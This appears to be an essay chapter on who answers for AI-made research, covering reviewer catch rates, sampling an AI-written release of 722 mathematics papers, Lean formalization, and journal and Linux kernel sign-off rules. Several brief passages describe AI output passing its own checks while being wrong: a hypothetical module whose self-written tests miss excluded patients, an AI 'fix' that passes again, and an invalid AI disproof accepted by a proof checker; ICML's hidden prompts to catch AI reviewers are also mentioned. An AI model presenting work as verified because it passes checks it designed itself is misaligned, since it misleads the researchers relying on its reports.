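In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn tested how many errors reviewers catch. They took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight, and 16 per cent didn't mention any. The reviewers did no better when they had to sign their reports.

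Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind in 2008. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent them to 607 of the journal's reviewers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29 per cent. Training improved this only slightly.

If a reader catches 29 per cent of flaws and 5 per cent of papers are flawed, the chance that a sample of 60 exposes a flaw falls to about 58 per cent. Two readers per paper who missed flaws independently would together catch about half of them (1 − 0.71²), raising the chance to roughly 78 per cent. But Schroter and her colleagues found that reviewers tended to notice the same error, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, so a second reader probably adds less than this.

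These rates don't transfer directly to proofs. A reviewer who finds three serious faults in a medical paper can recommend rejection and stop looking, so the studies may understate how often people would notice a single fatal error. But a wrong sign on page 40 of a proof is easier to miss than a badly designed trial.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the kind of checking that AI mathematics needs. For one of them, *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, people translated theorem statements from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations, then asked AI models from two developers to look for mistakes. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, all of which had passed human review. In seven others the translation was fine, but the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that its theorem needed to be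 true.

In the other study, *Paper2Lean* (2026), AI agents translated 20 research papers into Lean. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the originals, and two experts checked each paper. They judged 21 of 494 statements unfaithful, although every project compiled without gaps. The real number could be higher, since the experts may have missed some.

The 21 errors made up 4 per cent of the statements and occurred in seven of the 20 papers, or 35 per cent. If they had been scattered at random, about 13 papers would have had at least one. The affected papers had three errors each on average, so a reader who finds one unfaithful statement has good reason to check the rest of that paper before picking another paper at random.

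A team that spot-checks AI papers could estimate its catch rate, *d*, as journals have, by planting known errors in the readers' copies. If the readers find 9 of 20 planted errors, *d* is about 0.45. This estimate may be too high, because real errors have already got past whatever checks the producer ran and so may be subtler than planted ones. But it is still better than assuming that *d* is 1, as people do when they report only that a sample was clean.

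### Whether sampling preserves the rule

Suppose 60 specialists each read a different paper until they understood it, and agreed to answer for it. Those 60 papers would then satisfy the rule, but the status of the other 662 would not change. A mathematician who wanted to use a lemma from one of those 662 would have a better idea of the odds that it was sound, though she would still have nobody to explain why it was true.

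One possible defense of sampling is that the revised rule lets an accountable person understand how a source was tested instead of understanding the part itself. A statistician who designed the sample could explain how she chose the papers and what the result shows about the rest. This argument is fair, and it is enough for a few purposes. For example, someone who wants to know whether the model has improved at mathematics since last year needs only an error rate.

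However, the revised rule requires tests on parts of the same kind, and the release covers 17 branches of mathematics. A sample of 60 includes only three or four papers from each branch. If half the papers in a branch were flawed, four papers sampled from it would still all be sound one time in 16. A reader interested in algebraic geometry therefore learns little from the sample unless she assumes the model is about as reliable there as in combinatorics.

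An error rate for individual papers also gives limited assurance about a proof that depends on several of them. Leech and colleagues point out that the 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were sound would be 0.95³, or about 86 per cent.

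The strongest reply in defense of sampling is that senior scientists have always worked this way. The head of a laboratory doesn't repeat every measurement her students make. She looks over a few notebooks, asks some awkward questions and signs the paper. If that was enough for human science, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough for AI-written papers.

In the lake survey, a supervisor might remeasure 20 of the fish that Tomas had already measured. Tomas would still know how he had measured the others, and she could ask him about any of them, so her sample would be a second check on work that someone already understood. For most of OpenAI's papers, a spot-check would be the first time anyone had understood the argument. DeMillo and Lipton write that AI developers expect mathematicians to take hundreds of results seriously without having had people meaningfully examine even one of them.

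A supervisor's sample also works partly by affecting how people behave. Tomas doesn't know which fish she will pick, so he has a reason to measure all of them carefully. Sampling OpenAI's manuscripts can't affect how carefully they were prepared, because they are already finished. OpenAI may well check more before its next release if a sample embarrasses it, but that would improve only future papers and wouldn't help someone deciding whether to use one of these.

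Perhaps the model itself could take Tomas's role, since current AI systems can answer detailed questions about a proof. That would help somewhat with the unsampled papers, although its answers would need checking too. But mathematicians outside OpenAI couldn't question this model, because the company had not released it. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly.

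To the extent that anyone answered for the 722 papers, OpenAI did. It withdrew the three bad papers quickly, explained each withdrawal, and set up a procedure for revisions. This is a real form of accountability, better than Surgisphere's refusal to show its records. But an institution that promises to correct errors when others report them hasn't vouched for each paper, and readers still have to find the errors.

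### Choosing what to read

People with limited time can do much better than read at random if they choose only papers without Lean code, a rule that takes a minute to apply. Buzzard noted that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, and about 400 of the 722 manuscripts had none. If the 60 readers had drawn only from those, their chance of including the paper where the sign error began would have risen from 8 to about 15 per cent, and their chance of including at least one of the three from 23 to about 39 per cent.

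When a paper has a full formal proof, the kernel has already checked the argument, so a person can concentrate on whether the formal statement expresses what the paper claims. The paper on zeros beyond 7/8, for example, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts have already vetted. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites an analysis by Kallel and El Louadi of another release of AI-written results, in which the statements people had to audit were again a small part of the checked proof.

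Statements are short enough that readers should read every one rather than a sample. About 252 theorems remain after excluding the 38 whose code doesn't state the main result. If the agents that formalized them made mistakes as often as those in *Paper2Lean*, about 11 of the 252 statements would be unfaithful, and a sample of 60 would miss most of them. Two specialists each reading ten statements a day could finish in under three weeks. Long definitions would slow them down, as those of the sporadic groups did for the classification theorem.

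Mismatches between a written proof and its formal version can be small enough that it takes a specialist to notice them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* describes a preprint about OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. At one point the written proof needs an estimate that uses four additional derivatives, while the formal result it cites uses five. The preprint criticizes this mismatch but doesn't claim that the written proof is wrong. Still, a reader who trusts the written proof because a computer checked the formal one is assuming that the two match.

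Joins between papers, where one paper uses a result from another, also deserve more attention than random reading gives them. The sign error did two thirds of its damage through joins, in papers whose own reasoning may have been faultless. To check a join, a reader finds the exact result being used, checks whether the source paper proves it under the same assumptions, and traces it further back if that paper also borrowed it. She doesn't need to read either paper in full. For Hilbert's tenth problem, she would check two joins and learn which parts of the two supporting papers matter.

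Some of this work is mechanical. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* presents LeanTrail, a tool that traces which Lean theorems depend on a missing proof and leaves an AI model to make the harder judgement of whether a statement matches the paper. Because the tool keeps these tasks separate, the model can misjudge the match but can't mark an unproved theorem as proved. Papers without Lean code can't be traced this way, so a person or another AI system has to read the citations.

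If every paper is equally likely to be flawed, the same list of joins shows which to read first, because a critical error in a paper that *k* others depend on can invalidate up to *k* + 1 papers. Four other papers in the release cite the 7/8 result, so checking it could protect as many as five. Most papers presumably support nothing else in the release, so an error in one of them would affect only that paper.

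Alpöge's later proof gives a stronger result than the 7/8 theorem, both for the zeta function and for the related functions that OpenAI's paper covers. The 7/8 theorem is therefore true even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake, and papers that used only the theorem can cite the stronger result instead. Papers that borrowed a step from OpenAI's 199-page proof could still be wrong, because that step may be invalid even though the theorem is true.

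If readers choose the papers they most suspect and find that 10 per cent are flawed, this doesn't show that 10 per cent of the release is flawed. Surveys made for other purposes don't establish the overall error rate either. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the groups for new lemmas and methods that people could reuse. Xie corrected some statements and assumptions but did not certify the proofs or try to estimate an error rate. A sensible team would combine targeted and random checks. With time for 60 papers, it could read 40 that others depend on or that no computer has checked, and draw the remaining 20 at random to estimate the error rate across the whole collection.

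### Whether the release was worth the trouble

DeMillo and Lipton think mathematicians have no duty to do any of this. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which others read the proof, criticize it, simplify it and use it. This process depends on human attention, which is limited. An AI company can now produce manuscripts at almost no cost, but reading them takes as much work as before, so DeMillo and Lipton call the release "industrial pollution" and accuse OpenAI of treating mathematicians as unpaid moderators.

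Some mathematicians reacted the same way at the time. The Human Mathematics Association said on 7 October that nobody had asked for this work and that publishing over 700 documents at once was a show of power. Terence Tao shared its statement, 金融界 reports. OpenAI had helped set up an advisory group and said it had followed that group's advice on publication. The advisory group had also asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. TechSpot reports that OpenAI declined, saying it needed such tests to develop its tools.

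If a specialist needed a week for each paper, reading all 722 would take about 14 person-years. That is a lot of work, but not an unreasonable amount. In Hardwig's physics example, the West Coast group alone spent about 60 person-years analysing its share of the photographs. But those physicists chose their experiment, while OpenAI chose these problems and left others to decide whether the answers were worth their time.

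DeMillo and Lipton reject formal proof as a solution, partly because a computer can't check whether the definitions are right. Euler's formula is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. It holds for a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula applies to. The mistakes in 11 of the 50 *Annals* statements show that this is still a practical problem. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the formal proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the classification of finite simple groups are clear counterexamples.

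DeMillo and Lipton also object that somebody has to check the proof checker. They report that Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-written disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple rule for repeatedly halving or tripling numbers always leads to 1. The independent checker nanoda also accepted it because it had the same fault. A false lemma in a shared library is especially dangerous because any statement can be derived from a contradiction. DeMillo and Lipton fear that one undetected flaw could spread through everything built on it.

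The October release is weak evidence for this fear. The wrong sign did spread from one paper to others, but no kernel had checked those papers, and a kernel would very probably have rejected it. Kernels have had serious bugs, but a mathematician who gives up formal proof for that reason still has to rely on some other checker, and people who read for errors also do badly. The journals' reviewers missed most of the errors Schroter had planted.

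DeMillo and Lipton's remaining objection is that even a correct proof is nearly worthless if nobody can read it, because its value lies in the ideas other people can take from it. De Toffoli and Duede make a similar complaint about the Riemann proof. But the OpenAI manuscripts were written papers, some with Lean code attached, and Xie's survey treats them as a source of methods to extract.

OpenAI had good reason to publish the results. Had it kept them secret, mathematicians could have spent years on problems it had already solved, and nobody outside the company could have looked for mistakes. Making outside checks possible is a low standard, though, and the case for publishing all 722 papers on one day is weaker. A slower release, beginning with the papers that others depend on, would have given readers a chance to find the sign error before OpenAI published two more papers that failed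 because of it.

DeMillo and Lipton propose a test in which OpenAI would choose one theorem, submit an abstract for a short talk at an American Mathematical Society meeting, and send somebody who can explain the result, defend the definitions and take questions from the floor. "One genuinely interesting result will do," they write. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for such talks, and DeMillo and Lipton agree that acceptance certifies nothing. A talk would also be a poor way to find a wrong sign. But anyone who passed the test would understand a result and answer for it in public, which sampling cannot provide for the papers left unread.

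OpenAI says it will fund workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding major results produced by AI. These could give the most important papers in the release people who understand them, starting perhaps with Hilbert's tenth problem and the two results it depends on. A workshop for each of the 372 groups seems less likely.

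## Rules that require a human signature on AI-made work

If people read only a sample of AI-made papers, nobody answers for most of them. Journals and software projects can easily ensure that someone does by refusing any work that a person hasn't signed for, and many now do. A signature identifies someone to question and blame. But to be accountable, the signer must also be able to give reasons for the part she signs for, which she can do only if she understands it. Much therefore depends on what the rules require people to do before they sign.

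### Blame, review or understanding

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which sets standards for journals, asks the least of authors. Its position statement on AI tools (COPE, 2023) makes authors fully responsible for everything in their manuscript, including the parts a tool produced, and requires them to state which tool they used and how. The statement doesn't mention checking or understanding the tool's output.

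The 2026 Code of Conduct from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) has no separate AI provision. COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explains in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that AI tools change too fast for specific wording, and that journals should apply general principles such as transparency and accountability. Under COPE's more concrete retraction guidelines, journals should retract a paper if its authors concealed the involvement of AI or if there are serious concerns about accountability for the research, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

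Medical editors also require review. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which makes humans responsible for reviewing AI-assisted content and ensuring its accuracy. Its *Use of AI by Authors* tells authors to review and edit such content carefully, and forbids them to cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Authors largely decide for themselves how careful to be. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* recommends a declaration that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility.

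The preprint server arXiv also holds authors fully responsible for their papers' content, however they produced it, but it punishes only obvious neglect. The Decoder reports that authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check a model's output. After the ban, their new papers must pass peer review before arXiv accepts them. Examples of such evidence in CERN Courier (2026) include citations of papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban, but warned in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale.

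The strictest rule comes from software. Programmers who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also require contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. The maintainers, who decide what enters the kernel, can question a contributor until they are sure she fully understands how the code works.

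Even this rule may be hard to enforce. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces it to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where the developer Sasha Levin promised to write something down but not to enforce it. The maintainers also wanted contributors to name the model they had used. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names advertised proprietary companies and gave readers little information. But if a model turns out to repeat a particular mistake, its name would help people find other places where it made that mistake.

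*Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (Di Bella, Bürger and colleagues, 2025) is a non-binding report from a 2025 workshop of German researchers who study the universe and matter (ErUM). It describes broad agreement that "machines cannot relieve humans of their responsibility". According to the report, researchers must remain able to verify results and should store their prompts and settings as part of the research data.

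Compliance is poor even with the simplest demand, disclosing AI use. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, cites a study by He and Bu in which about 70 per cent of journals had a policy on AI models, but only about 0.1 per cent of the papers examined since 2023 disclosed using one. The rate had risen to 0.43 per cent by early 2025. Authors may have good reason not to disclose. In an experiment with 402 Americans, which Mirończuk also cites, participants trusted a scientist who delegated research tasks to a language model less than one who delegated them to a PhD student.

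### A module that passed its tests

In a hypothetical case, Nadia, a doctor who can't program, studies whether a drug shortens hospital stays. She has records of 200 patients from several hospitals, half of whom took the drug. An AI system writes a module that calculates the average stay in each group, along with 40 tests that use made-up patients. The module passes all 40. Nadia reports that patients stayed an average of 6 days with the drug and 8 without it, and she signs the paper.

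A year later, a reader who has obtained the data notices that the averages cover only 180 patients. The module leaves out anyone without a discharge date. Twenty patients, all of them on the drug, were still in hospital when the study ended, each after 30 days. The tests couldn't reveal this because every made-up patient had gone home. Counting the 20 at 30 days each, the average stay with the drug is

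(80 × 6 + 20 × 30) / 100 = 10.8 days,

and the true figure is higher, because those patients hadn't left yet. The drug group stayed longer than the other group.

Here is what each rule, applied to Nadia's module, would allow others to ask her.

| Rule | Question | Nadia's answer |
|---|---|---|
| COPE | Which tool did you use, and do you accept responsibility? | She named it in the paper, and she does. |
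| ICMJE | Did you review the output carefully? | She ran the tests, and the averages looked plausible. |
| arXiv | Why does the paper contain obvious signs of unchecked output? | It doesn't contain any. |
| ErUM | How could you verify the result? | She could have counted the patients, but she didn't. |
| Linux kernel | What does the module do with a patient who has no discharge date? | She doesn't know, so she shouldn't have submitted it. |

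Nadia can answer satisfactorily under the first and third rules, and passably under the second, even though her main finding is wrong. She can usefully apologise and withdraw the paper, but that doesn't explain what happened to the 20 patients.

The ErUM standard does better, and it doesn't require her to read code. To check the module, she only had to notice that 200 patients went in and 180 came out. A person can often verify a part without fully understanding it if she knows what to compare.

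The kernel's rule is probably the only one that would have stopped the paper before publication, and only if someone had thought to ask about missing dates. Understanding the code would not have been enough to catch the mistake. A programmer could read the module, correctly explain that it skips incomplete records, and see nothing wrong, because programs often do that. Nadia, the doctor, knew that patients without a discharge date might be the sickest ones, but she didn't know that the module skipped them.

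### Blame without control

Nadia could have refused the module or shown it to a statistician, but some signers have less choice. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called such people "moral crumple zones." They absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes the worry as responsibility falling on the nearest human even when that person had little meaningful control.

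Suppose the hospital has trained Nadia to check AI-written modules and now requires her to sign 30 a week. A proper check takes three hours, so she can check at most 13 in a 40-hour week. She must sign the other 17 without a proper check or miss her quota. If one of those 17 fails, the hospital can blame her because she signed it, even though the hospital set the quota.

This is unfair to Nadia, and it may also make errors more likely. The threat of blame gives her a motive to look for mistakes, but she has no time. Her managers could hire a second checker, but they have less reason to do so if the blame will fall on her. Readers who see a signature may also check less. The kernel's instruction not to submit code one can't defend protects only contributors who are free to refuse, so such a rule also needs to bind whoever sets the workload.

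### Tying responsibility to reasons

Several proposals from 2026 specify what a signer must know, so that signing is not just a formality. Mirończuk argues that authors need "authorial warrant" for each claim in their own contribution, meaning they must be able to understand, justify and defend it. On this view, someone without access to the reasons a claim depends on is responsible for it in name only. As a practical test, an author should be able to reconstruct the reasoning without offering the model's output as sufficient justification. Limiting the requirement to an author's own contribution develops one of the options that Levy considered.

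Mirończuk distinguishes routine use of a model from "cognitive delegation", in which the model's output is the basis for a substantive choice. Having a model collect possible references is routine if the author assesses each one and doesn't assume that the list is complete, but it becomes cognitive delegation if the model's list determines which sources count. Authors who delegate in this way don't have to be able to produce the work from scratch, but they must evaluate the output by a method that suits the task.

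Nadia delegated a choice of this kind without noticing. Whether to count patients still in hospital is a medical and statistical decision, and she could have defended or rejected the choice if someone had described it to her in one sentence. She needed to know which decisions the module contained, even if she didn't understand every line of it. Unnoticed choices like this are a serious difficulty for authorial warrant, because a person can't ask for the reasons behind a choice she doesn't know about.

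Ye's proposal helps with this. An institution would list in advance the judgments that need a human owner, who must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, answer challenges and take responsibility for corrections. In peer review, the list would include judging a paper's novelty and making the final recommendation. A reviewer could use a model's criticism if she had assessed it independently and could defend it. For a hospital study, the list might include which patients to exclude, and Nadia would then have had to find out the reasoning behind the exclusions. A list can't cover a decision nobody foresaw, but the same few decisions come up in most studies of a given type.

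Ye contrasts this with detecting AI use. The machine learning conference ICML used hidden prompts in 2026 to find reviewers who had broken a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions linked to suspect reviews. This method can show that a reviewer used AI, but not whether they could have defended the review.

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, put a similar requirement into symbols. For a claim *g*, let *P*(*g*) = 1 mean that researchers present it as warranted, *V*(*g*) = 1 that humans have completed the checks it needs, and *R*(*g*) be the set of people who take responsibility for it. Then

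*P*(*g*) = 1 ⟹ *V*(*g*) = 1 and *R*(*g*) ≠ ∅.

The condition does not depend on how much of the work an AI system did. The formula alone would let one person check the work while another signs, which is the same loophole as in the weaker version of the rule. Stoyanov and Ilieva close it in their text by requiring the person responsible to control the process and understand the essential chain of evidence and inference, so attaching a name without real control doesn't count. They would also set *V*(*g*) = 0 for Nadia's result, despite the 40 passed tests, because she never examined the central calculation.

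### Verified but not understood

Heidari and Mohseni begin with the scientific community rather than the individual signer. They set two conditions for delegating a task to AI. The community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also continue to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

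A statistician could have understood Nadia's module in an afternoon, so it might pass the first part of the test even though she couldn't read it. But Heidari and Mohseni also recommend that a named author answer for each conclusion, and that researchers use a method only if they understand it well enough to judge whether it fits the problem. Nadia did neither properly. Heidari and Mohseni prefer requirements that others can check. An examiner or reviewer can ask a researcher to defend a result without the model, but nobody can see whether she formed her own view before consulting it.

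One proposal uses two labels for results that arrive faster than people can absorb them. A finding is *verified* if someone has checked it by methods the community accepts, such as the authors' own validation, an independent replication or a formal proof. It is *understood* if people in that community can also explain, defend and contest it. A paper reporting an AI-found result would state whether any human can explain why it holds, and a paper relying on an unexplained finding would disclose that it does. People would first try to explain the findings that many others depend on or whose failure would be costly.

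On the day of its release, the Riemann proof would have been verified but not understood, and it seems accurate and useful to print that on a paper. A signature alone would not have shown the difference, because Alpöge's name was on the announcement whether or not he could explain a lemma.

However, the label "verified" covers too much. It would apply to a proof accepted by several kernels, and arguably also to Nadia's paper, because running tests is a form of author validation. Another team could even replicate her result with the same module and the same 180 patients. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that verification doesn't establish truth. The label would be more informative if it also named the check. For example, "passed 40 tests written by the same AI system" would have warned readers.

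Understanding also matters when someone has to fix a mistake. Heidari and Mohseni let AI systems fix routine bugs, but if an error changes the result, they require researchers to understand what went wrong and why the fix is right. Suppose Nadia asks the AI system for a correction, and it counts each missing stay as 30 days. The module now reports 10.8 days and passes its tests again. Unless she understands that 30 days is only a minimum for those patients, she will accept another wrong number.

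The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (2026) has sixteen authors, including Bartosz Naskręcki, who made the online atlas of the Riemann proof. Heidari and Mohseni say it bases its norms for AI in mathematics on the value of understanding. If so, whether the signer can teach the argument to someone else matters more than whom the signature makes responsible for errors.

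In her paper with Mohseni, Heidari discloses that the wording of the two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, which she adopted with minor changes, and that Claude drafted several passages from points she supplied. A ban on AI text would exclude the paper, but authorial warrant would allow it if its authors can defend the test, regardless of who first phrased it.

### Whether colleagues are a precedent

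Heidari and Mohseni address the objection that scientists have always depended on work they don't understand. Their main answer is that others can still question a human expert. They add that when researchers stopped doing a task themselves in the past, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers. They also argue that earlier tools took over single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can do the checking and criticism as well.

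The word "usually" matters here. For more than a decade, group theorists thought Mason had a complete proof of the quasithin case, but part of it didn't exist. The retired programmer who chose the haze number in Amira's climate model may never have known why it worked. Heidari and Mohseni could fairly reply that mathematicians treated the missing proof as a defect and spent years repairing it. It is less clear that climate scientists treat every unexplained number as a defect.

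AI authorship also does not always leave a gap in understanding. Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood their AI-found proof well enough to improve it. The answer therefore works against anyone who defends relying on an unexplained AI-made part by pointing to ordinary dependence on experts. But it is no reason to treat such a part worse than an equally unexplained human one. Heidari and Mohseni's first labelling rule covers only AI-found results, but by their own reasoning Amira's haze number should also be labelled "not understood".

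Their point about checking is harder to answer. Nadia's AI system wrote both the module and the tests, and the same omission affected both. A colleague could have made the same two mistakes. But a hospital would seldom let one colleague write the analysis, design all the checks and review the outcome, and with AI that is the easiest arrangement to set up.

### The developer as the accountable party

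If the signer can't explain part of the work, one option is to hold the company that made the model responsible instead. A company can pay compensation, which a model can't, and Peters argued that developers can be accountable for a system without fully understanding it.

To answer for Nadia's module, though, the developer would need to know that the module existed, what she had asked for, and that some patients were still in hospital. It would then have to explain why the code skipped them. It could more easily learn how its model behaves in general. If it had the model write 1,000 analyses of data with missing dates, and 30 of them silently dropped patients, it could publish that 3 per cent rate and warn users to count their records. Under the revised rule, which accepts an understanding of suitable tests, it could then be accountable for the model's reliability on such tasks. But Nadia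 would still have to find out whether her own module had dropped patients.

Di Bella and colleagues hold users responsible for scientific results and software developers responsible for documenting every feature of their software. This works well for an ordinary statistics package, whose developers can state in the manual that it ignores incomplete records. But a language model writes a new program for each request, so no manual can describe what the next program will do. If people kept their prompts and settings, as the ErUM researchers want, someone could at least investigate afterwards.

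A developer that publishes results itself has fewer excuses for leaving them without an accountable person. OpenAI chose the problems behind its 722 manuscripts, had access to the unreleased model, and decided when to publish. It could have asked a mathematician to learn each argument and sign for it before release.
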